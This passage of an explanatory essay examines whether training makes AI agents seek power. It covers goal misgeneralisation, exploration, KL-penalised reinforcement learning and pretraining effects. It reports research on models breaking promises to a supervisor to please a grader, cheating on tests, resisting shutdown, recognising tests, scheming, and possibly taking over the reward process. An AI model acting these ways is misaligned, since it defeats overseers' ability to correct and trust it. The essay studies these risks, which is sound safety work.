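Symmetry depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Many ordinary methods make fully connected networks equivariant even under rotations, which mix the values of different inputs. Adaptive methods, which give each weight its own step size, preserve equivariance under permutations but not under rotations.

### Outcomes as symbols and as images

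Equivariance concerns symmetry between inputs, whereas the power-seeking argument concerns symmetry between outcomes. The two coincide if each outcome has its own input, which is 1 when the outcome is present and 0 otherwise. Swapping the cherry with the apple then only swaps two inputs, which a fully connected network treats alike.

If the agent sees pictures instead, there may be no permutation of pixels that turns one outcome into the other. Suppose a simple learner predicts reward by summing the weights of the lit pixels. The cherry lights four pixels and the apple lights one different pixel. The weights start at zero, and each training step raises the weight of every lit pixel by a tenth of the current error. If the cherry is worth 1, each step closes 40% of the gap between the predicted and true reward, because four weights rise together, compared with only 10% if the apple is worth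 1.

After five training steps, the learner values a rewarded cherry at 0.92 and a rewarded apple at 0.41. If it has already learned that a banana is worth 0.5, it picks the cherry when the cherry carries the reward, but picks the banana when the apple carries it. The learner is therefore not neutral between the cherry and the apple, even though scrambling the pixels would make no difference to it. Two more training steps on the apple would be enough to make it pick the apple over the banana.

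More training doesn't help when two descriptions of the goal fit every example, as in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure in mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

### Networks as voting rules

Experimenters can measure a network's neutrality directly in elections by renaming the candidates and running the same network again. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks to name the winners of artificial elections. They compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a "word embedding classifier", which turns each ballot into a list of numbers and averages the lists. The average doesn't depend on the order of the voters, so this design is anonymous by construction.

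In one experiment, the networks were trained on elections decided by an existing voting rule, and they scored much worse on neutrality than on accuracy. The word embedding classifier trained on plurality rule, which counts first places, predicted the wrong winners in 4.6% of elections but failed the neutrality test in 19.5%, even though plurality rule is perfectly neutral. The other architectures also showed large violations, whichever voting rule they learned.

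The test is strict, since a network passes on an election only if it responds correctly to all of 50 random renamings. Even so, the classifier's errors must have been concentrated in particular elections, perhaps the close ones. The elections had between one and seven candidates. If the classifier had made independent errors on 4.6% of the renamed elections, it would have failed the test on more than five sixths of the elections with at least five candidates, and on more than a third of all elections.

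In another experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou rewarded the networks for satisfying certain principles rather than for imitating a voting rule. One such principle was never to choose a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. Neutrality was not among the principles, so the neutrality scores show how neutral the networks became without being rewarded for it.

| Network | Elections passing the neutrality test | Elections passing the anonymity test |
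|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Convolutional | 67.2% | 85.2% |
| Word embedding classifier | 72.5% | 100% |
| Word embedding classifier, averaged over renamings | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows a reliable remedy. The program renames the candidates in every possible way, runs the network on each version, translates the answers back and averages them. This takes 120 runs with five candidates but would take more than 10^18 with 20, so the method is of little use for an agent that faces thousands of outcomes. Training on renamed copies of the elections worked less well. Compared with training on the same number of new elections, it didn't reliably make the networks more neutral and sometimes made them less neutral.

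However, these scores describe individual networks, whereas Turner's criterion concerns probabilities across many training runs. Each candidate had its own inputs in these experiments, so renaming candidates only permuted the inputs of the fully connected network. If every election had had the same number of candidates, training would have favoured none of them on average, although each run would still have ended with small biases arising from its own random starting weights. The actual elections varied in size, and candidates with high numbers appeared only in the larger ones, so the data were not symmetric between candidates. Most of the results come from a single random seed (the number that determines all the random choices in a run), which makes it hard to tell a bias shared by all runs from one that arose by chance in a single run.

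### Colour against shape

Experiments that repeat the same training many times can separate the two. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the maze agents that had learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found that the original test was flawed because the program shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a smaller maze with clearly visible objects, which also cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents.

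The main experiment tested 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, on the same 1,000 mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. An experimenter would have concluded that agents prefer colour to shape after testing only the red line, but might have concluded that the preference varies from agent to agent after testing only the green one.

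Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. An agent that relies on the green grid can see a green line but not a red one. It may choose a green line over a yellow gem, and this apparent preference for shape comes from its reliance on the green grid. Across agents trained on a black background, the preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the yellow gem and the red line, and the rest remains unexplained. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

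A convolutional network has separate weights for each colour grid, all initially drawn from the same distribution, so swapping red and green throughout would make no difference on average. With a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. With the game's usual textured backgrounds, whose colours are not evenly distributed, the results for red and green lines differed much more. Random initial weights therefore made training approximately neutral between the two colours only when the background was symmetric between them.

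The random seed can also produce rare behaviour. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained a handful of agents would probably never see such a case. The average over seeds may therefore be less informative for a forecast about one system than for a forecast about many.

Brown and Young (2026) later tested more shapes and colours in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach one of 12 objects, which combined three colours with four shapes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

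The agents favoured some shapes over others. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things to diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a model that estimates how strongly each feature shapes what an agent pursues. The estimates were 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for both rings and plus signs, and 3.5 for diamonds. For colours, they were 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. The estimates for red and blue were nearly equal, as one would expect if each occupies one colour grid.

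Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so a difference between two agents could reflect chance. The pattern across all 298 agents is better evidence. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, so the original preference for colour was not a general fact about such networks. None of these features has an obvious connection with power. A bias towards crosses would change how often agents seek power only if crosses marked outcomes that require more or fewer options.

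### Exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Difficulty of exploration is more closely related to power, because outcomes that require power often take many steps to reach. The game *Montezuma's Revenge* is an extreme case. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to get the key, which is the first reward. If this took only 20 choices, each with one correct move out of five, random play would succeed about once in 95 trillion attempts.

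The deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 algorithm, combines Q-learning with a neural network and explores by occasionally acting at random. It scored 0 after 200 million frames of play. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the same score for another algorithm, A3C, after 72 hours of play. Its trained agent tended to die almost immediately.

Turner and Tadepalli conclude that changing the reward can't make DQN train an agent that leaves the first room, because a reward elsewhere never affects the weights of an agent that never gets out. This slightly overstates how confined the agent is during training. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that DQN had visited two rooms after 50 million frames, compared with 15 for a version that received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. But an agent can enter a second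 room by chance without learning to go there.

The resulting asymmetry favours outcomes close to the start. If the only reward is for remaining in the initial state, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If that reward is swapped with the one for finishing the game, a weak algorithm will not learn to finish, so the inequality in Turner's criterion fails. In the earlier Pac-Man model, where q was the proportion of training runs in which Pac-Man never discovered the corridor, DQN's q would be close to 1, and death would be the more likely outcome for every version of the goal.

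Turner and Tadepalli then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. The reward again depends on the items the agent holds at the end, with a different positive weight for each. If the agent stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two weights then makes the agent leave to fetch the sword. The swap matters only for an imperfect learner, because an agent that could finish with both items would leave with or without the swap, since both are worth more than the key alone.

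Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to places it has reached and explores from there, removed most of the difficulty. In *Go-Explore* (2019), two versions of it scored 43,763 and 666,474, and *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that it can substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million. Turner and Tadepalli infer that rewards could redirect Go-Explore to many different combinations of items. This is plausible, but they did not train Go-Explore on permuted rewards. A high score under the game's usual reward shows that an algorithm can reach distant rooms, but doesn't establish that it would go to whichever room a new reward favoured.

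Better exploration didn't always make the agent more careful to survive. The game has no penalty for losing a life, and one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left. A bug prevents a player on their last life from reaching the next level, so the agent had used up lives it turned out to need. The experimenters responded by ending the game at the first death.

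Designers can also compensate for poor exploration by rewarding intermediate steps. When experimenters rewarded an A3C agent for reaching a series of chosen locations, it consistently got out of the first room and scored 400 on average. But these rewards led towards a particular exit. To redirect the agent to a different room, the designers might have to choose new locations as well as move the final reward. Turner therefore asks whether such guidance helps at least as much with the permuted versions of a reward as with the original.

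### Are better algorithms easier to redirect?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms become easier to redirect as they improve. A useful algorithm can train agents for many tasks, so changing the reward should change what its agents do. They therefore expect that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. On this view, earlier agents failed to resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complex behaviour, so their passivity isn't evidence about more capable agents.

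An earlier experiment offers some support. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) describes a method that first explores *Montezuma's Revenge* without any reward, then uses what it finds to plan for different rewards. When the reward was for crossing a particular room, the agent sometimes took a detour to collect an extra key and open another door. The new method failed in two of five runs, while an established exploration method failed in all five. The new method had visited only slightly more rooms, but it may have reached more of the difficult places within them. With so few runs, this is weak evidence. If the two methods were equally reliable, chance alone would give the new one all three successes about one time in twelve.

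The maze experiments suggest a limit to the speculation. Brown and Young trained most of their agents in two stages, changing the rewarded object in between. In the training curves they show, performance usually dropped after the change and then recovered quickly, so the new reward redirected the agents. But the agents kept some of their earlier preferences when they faced new pairs of objects. One trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued redness more, and crosses much less, than one trained on red crosses alone. A model that used both stages predicted the preferred object in 88% of test pairs, compared with 77% for a model that used only the last stage. An algorithm can therefore be good at teaching an agent to earn the current reward, while the agent's behaviour in other situations still depends on its earlier training and on which features are easy to learn.

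Different training methods may reduce this problem. Standard training maximises average reward across levels, so it can neglect the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from a stand-in. An alternative is to minimise the agent's worst regret across levels, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that an agent can learn the stand-in if training approximately maximises average reward, but not if it approximately minimises worst regret. In experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they didn't always find a policy that minimises worst regret.

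An agent can also be capable without being sensitive to reward. Turner's example is imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy demonstrations. It has no reward function to permute, and it is biased towards whatever its demonstrators did. Changing the demonstrations would redirect it, but only towards behaviour that someone can demonstrate. An imitator could therefore become very capable without meeting Turner's criterion, and whether it sought power would depend largely on how often its demonstrators did.

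## Pretrained language models and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of mostly human text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word. Developers then adapt the model, partly with example conversations and partly with reinforcement learning, in which it writes many responses and a grader scores them. The grader is usually an automated process, such as a program that checks whether code works. Developers also train agents this way, since a response can be a sequence of actions, such as editing files and running commands.

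Such an agent favors some actions over others before it receives any reward. If a user asks it to tidy a folder, it will very probably list the files and move some of them. It will almost never begin by copying itself to another computer, because hardly any human text about tidying folders continues that way. An untrained agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* missed distant rooms because they were hard to reach, whereas a language model may be able to copy itself and still hardly ever try.

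### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model puts more probability on responses that it rarely gave before. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

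At the best compromise, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives the formula

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The first factor, π₀(y), preserves the starting model's tendencies. The second factor raises the probability of responses with high rewards. In it, exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718. A smaller β makes a given difference in reward matter more. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives probabilities that add up to 1.

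The total cancels out when we compare two responses, so their odds after training are their odds before training multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. Suppose the starting model favours restraint over a power-seeking act by a million to one, and β is 0.1. The act becomes more likely than restraint only if exp(d/0.1) is more than a million. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the act needs a reward advantage above about 1.38. If the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantage can't exceed 1, so restraint stays more likely even if it always fails and the act always succeeds.

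| β | Reward advantage the act needs | Probability of the act if its advantage is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | about 1 in 370,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | practically 100% |

With β at 0.1, training is far from neutral between restraint and the act. Restraint is practically certain if it earns 1 and the act earns 0. A neutral procedure would make the act practically certain if the rewards were swapped, but its probability is only 2.2%. Even the one-sided inequality fails, because the starting model's bias favours restraint; it would hold if the starting model favoured the act. With β at 0.05 or below, the reward outweighs this bias and training is close to neutral between the two.

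The number of power-seeking options matters much less here than in the original count. Suppose 1,000 power-seeking acts each start with a millionth of restraint's probability, and all earn the same reward. Together they start with a thousandth of restraint's probability, so the advantage they need falls from 1.38 to 0.69. If every option were weighted equally, the thousand acts would make power-seeking a thousand times as likely as restraint with no advantage at all.

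Lowering β restores neutrality only among behaviours that the model can already produce. If π₀(y) is zero, no reward can make the trained model produce y. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but they learn only from responses that they produce in training. If an act has a probability of one in a million and the model writes 100,000 responses, there is a 90% chance that the act never appears for the grader to score. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives, since training can reward or penalise only those that the model happens to explore.

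An act can also be rare even when its parts are common. Suppose a plan for gaining power has five steps, and the starting model takes each step with probability 1/16, independently of the others. The probability of the whole plan is about one in a million. If training on various other tasks raises the probability of each step to 1/2, the probability of the whole plan rises to 1 in 32, even though no grader scored that plan during training.

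Ties are a second exception. If two responses earn the same reward, exp(d/β) is 1 for any β, so their relative odds stay the same as after pretraining, whereas a neutral procedure would make them equally likely. Ties are probably common, since a grader that checks only whether code works gives the same score to a model whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is a good score.

### Staying close without a penalty

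Reinforcement learning seems to keep a model near its starting point even when developers leave out the penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies responses that someone else supplies. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both methods could reach similar performance on the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning weakened the models' earlier abilities, and reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

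To find out why, they built a smaller task from pictures of handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so a network could solve the task in many ways. How much a network forgot about an earlier task depended almost entirely on its KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task. A single curve relating forgetting to this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this task and 71% in the language models.

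The experimenters also worked out which correct answers would require the least change. A network trained on those answers by supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning does well here because it finds a nearby solution, and other methods can do the same. A comparison of four training methods traced the effect to "on-policy" learning, in which a model learns from its own responses. Whether the model also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

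A theorem in the same paper shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient training ends at the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a model fails 60% of the time, succeeds by method A 30% of the time and succeeds by method B 10%. The closest policy that never fails uses A 75% of the time and B 25%, with a divergence of 0.92. Always using B would give a divergence of 2.30. The two methods keep their original ratio of 3 to 1. The formula with the penalty gives the same result as β approaches zero.

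In a different simplified model, from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, training keeps widening an initial gap between equally rewarded actions. Every action has its own adjustable score, and each update changes the score in proportion to the action's current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the average. Of two equally rewarded actions, the likelier one therefore gets the larger boost. Starting from the same 60%, 30% and 10%, the ratio of A to B would rise from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1 by the time the model succeeds 90% of the time, and to about 24 to 1 at 99%. The difference probably arises because the theorem in *RL's Razor* treats training as an idealised series of exact reweightings. In both models, training doesn't correct an unequal start between equally rewarded behaviours, and it may make the inequality larger.

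With enough training, a difference in rewards outweighs a model's initial tendencies. Geodesic considers a model that can complete a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. If cheating is rare enough at first, the model learns the honest method, but with more training it switches to cheating, because in this setup the behavior with the highest reward always dominates eventually. When each update depends on a small random sample of responses, some runs pick up cheating early, even from a starting point that looks safe on average, so a developer could get different results from the same starting model.

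Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one lead to the same actions in training but to different actions elsewhere. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures of the two had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations. Geodesic stresses that this is an illustration and not proof about language models, but reports that Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in language models they had deliberately built as mixtures.

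Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether their results hold for the largest models. They also measured general abilities, such as answering factual questions, rather than restraint. A model could keep all its knowledge of chemistry while becoming more likely to deceive people. Whether it does depends on what training rewards and how long it continues.

### Reward-seeking in a large training run

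The most direct evidence about a large model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to pursue whatever its grader rewards. Its ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model pursuing either goal acts the same way.

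They therefore made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Snapshot | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
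|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

These figures provide a rough test of neutrality, with the model's belief about the grader in place of the reward function. The earlier snapshot keeps its promise 76% of the time when it believes the grader rewards honesty, but breaks it only 40% of the time when it believes the grader rewards completion, which is a strong bias towards honesty. The late snapshot's figures are 91% and 87%, so swapping the belief almost exactly swaps the behaviour. One would expect this if prolonged reinforcement learning gradually removes the starting model's preferences.

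This result comes from only one task, though, and the documents did more than change beliefs about the grader. Without the documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as it did under the belief that the grader rewards completion. On the earlier snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest in general. The late snapshot's near-symmetry may therefore be partly a coincidence.

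Coding tests with less moral content gave similar results. The documents attributed different style preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks, to the grader and to users or developers. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences on average across 14 evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two parties other than the grader, the balance between them changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to whatever documents it had read.

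Højmark and colleagues ran a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The documents about the grader shifted the model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward.

But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for this effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

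A model can seek reward without seeking power. If it wants a good score from a grader, it will usually do the task, and if the grader rewards accepting shutdown, it has a reason to accept. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave unpredictably when no grader is present, and that in the extreme case it might try to take over the process that produces the reward. Their definition also covers schemers, which please the grader to protect some other goal, and their tests don't distinguish schemers from models that want approval for its own sake.

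The results are also relevant to Turner's earlier prediction that reward would probably not be an agent's main aim. He had acknowledged that training on a broad mixture of tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, and o3's training seems to have done something like this.

### How a rare trait can spread

*Physics of RL* offers a mathematical model of why varied training might have this effect. In each training environment, the AI can either think about what the grader wants or rely on habits that suit that environment. Thinking about the grader starts out rare but earns more reward on average. When it succeeds in one environment, it also becomes more common in similar ones, and it spreads more widely than a habit for solving one kind of puzzle.

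In simulations, reward-seeking came to dominate once there were enough different environments, however rare it was at first. The number of environments needed, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, followed a roughly straight line, so whenever the starting probability fell tenfold, the number needed grew by about the same factor each time. A prior of a million to one against a behaviour would then delay it but not prevent it, provided that training could be varied enough.

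The result depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking has to give better results on average, and it has to transfer between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. In the model, every response also belongs to one of two types, and improvement in one type doesn't help the other. One commenter objected that reward-seeking may only be an addition to the skills needed for each task, in which case it would be an extra burden with little benefit. According to the essay, the same analysis could apply to instrumental power-seeking if power-seeking helped in a large enough share of training environments. That condition may not hold, because extra power is of little use in many tasks, such as fixing a bug.

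*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace qualitative arguments of this kind with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. They consider it crucial to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that interventions can address the root cause.

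A trait can also spread when the grader takes no notice of it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. In the simplest case, a response either has the trait or lacks it, and the pressure on the trait is its covariance with reward:

p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

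Here p is the proportion of responses that have the trait. Suppose responses that gather extra permissions receive an average reward of 0.6 and the others receive 0.5. If half of the responses gather permissions, the pressure is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. If only one in a million does, the pressure is about 250,000 times weaker. If none does, the pressure is zero, so it can't increase a trait that is absent from the starting behaviour.

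The paper illustrates this with a small simulated policy. The reward depended on the hidden quality of each action, not on traits. Traits still became more common if they tended to accompany good actions, and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. Power-seeking could therefore spread without anyone rewarding it if it tended to accompany success. Restraint could spread for the same reason in training where agents that overstep their permissions tend to fail.

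### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining determines which traits are present when reinforcement learning starts. Pretraining text includes a lot about AI, from science fiction to research on scheming, and much of it describes machines that resist control. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave like the machines it describes. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI.

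One model was trained on ordinary web text. A second was trained on web text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents described AI systems that misbehave, and the other's described AI systems that behave well when much is at stake.

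The experimenters then presented each model with scenarios and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They wrote the misaligned action to serve a wide range of goals, for instance by preserving the model, gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The scenarios came from articles and textbooks. The invented documents described situations like those in the article scenarios, but none covered the textbook scenarios.

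| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The strongest result is the effect of the positive stories, which also appears on questions the stories didn't cover. The negative stories had little effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text may partly reflect near-random answers from a small model and needn't indicate a tendency to seek power.

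In the formula, going from 45% to 9% makes the odds of a misaligned choice about eight times lower. The stories therefore changed the starting point substantially, but by far less than the million to one in the example. At β = 0.1, a moderately misguided reward could undo the change, since a reward advantage of 0.21 would be enough.

All four models then went through the same further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also asked the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one with positive stories 9%. The model with negative stories ended with a lower rate of misaligned actions than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The further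 training didn't include the kind of long reinforcement learning that o3 received, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through such training.

### Restraint or ambition?

Training on human text could make extreme power-seeking rare. Most people who want to cure a disease apply for a grant, and few consider seizing the world's laboratories. A model that imitates them will tend to look for ordinary solutions, even if a more drastic one would achieve more. The results from the filtered model don't show whether human writing on subjects other than AI has this effect. Removing most of the text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but more than half remained on each kind of question. The remaining ones may have come from other human writing or from a small model's confusion.

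The same text could supply motives that a network with random weights would lack. People fear death, compete for status and resent being controlled, and they write about all of this at length. A model might therefore object to its own deletion because characters in its position usually object. This would not be instrumental convergence, since the model wouldn't need to have a long-term goal or calculate that surviving would help achieve it. It might even resist shutdown when shutdown would help with its task. Such behaviour could be dangerous, but it would be poor evidence for the power-seeking theorems.

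Both readings may be correct for different kinds of behaviour. Pleading for more time is common in human writing, whereas secretly taking over a data centre is rare outside fiction. If the starting model pleads in one response out of 20, pleading needs a reward advantage of about 0.29 to become the more likely choice at β = 0.1, compared with 1.38 for an act with starting odds of a million to one against. Starting from a human-like model would then protect weakly against mild self-preservation and more strongly against extreme acts, as long as further training doesn't build up the extreme acts from smaller steps.

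### Shutdown tests and staged scenarios

A model's behaviour in a test may come from its instructions or from how the scenario is set up rather than from a general tendency. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that illustrates this. Language models worked through a series of questions, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they were told that running the command again would trigger a script that shut them down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions.

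Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown may arise in some leading systems in some situations, and may be hard to remove. The result is relevant to the power-seeking argument because shutdown would have stopped the models from finishing their task. But their instructions were to answer the questions, and a model that carries on may be giving this instruction priority over the shutdown notice. It needn't value survival or any goal beyond the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the findings aren't strong evidence of resistance when both the request to shut down and the reasons for it are clear. It adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

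An instruction can produce dangerous behaviour, and users will give agents tasks that shutdown would interrupt. Forecasts still depend on why a model resists shutdown. If the instruction causes the resistance, clearer instructions about priorities should reduce it. If the model values its own continuation, it should also resist when it has no task to finish, or when the task itself requires it to stop. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by varying the task and the shutdown notice independently.

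Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that answer. In another, GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between users and a grader as a test and submits the code that users would prefer. This is why the experimenters changed the models' beliefs by training them on documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. The questions that Tice and colleagues used have a similar weakness, since a model can tell which of the two options a well-behaved assistant would pick. Choosing an option is also much easier than carrying it out.

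Even a well-designed test covers only some situations. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking relative to a range of inputs, because a model may try to please the user in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training. A tendency to avoid shutdown could vary in the same way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes two claims. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Evidence for the first claim supports the second only if the tendency carries over to situations where resisting would require far more planning, and do far more harm to people, than answering another question.
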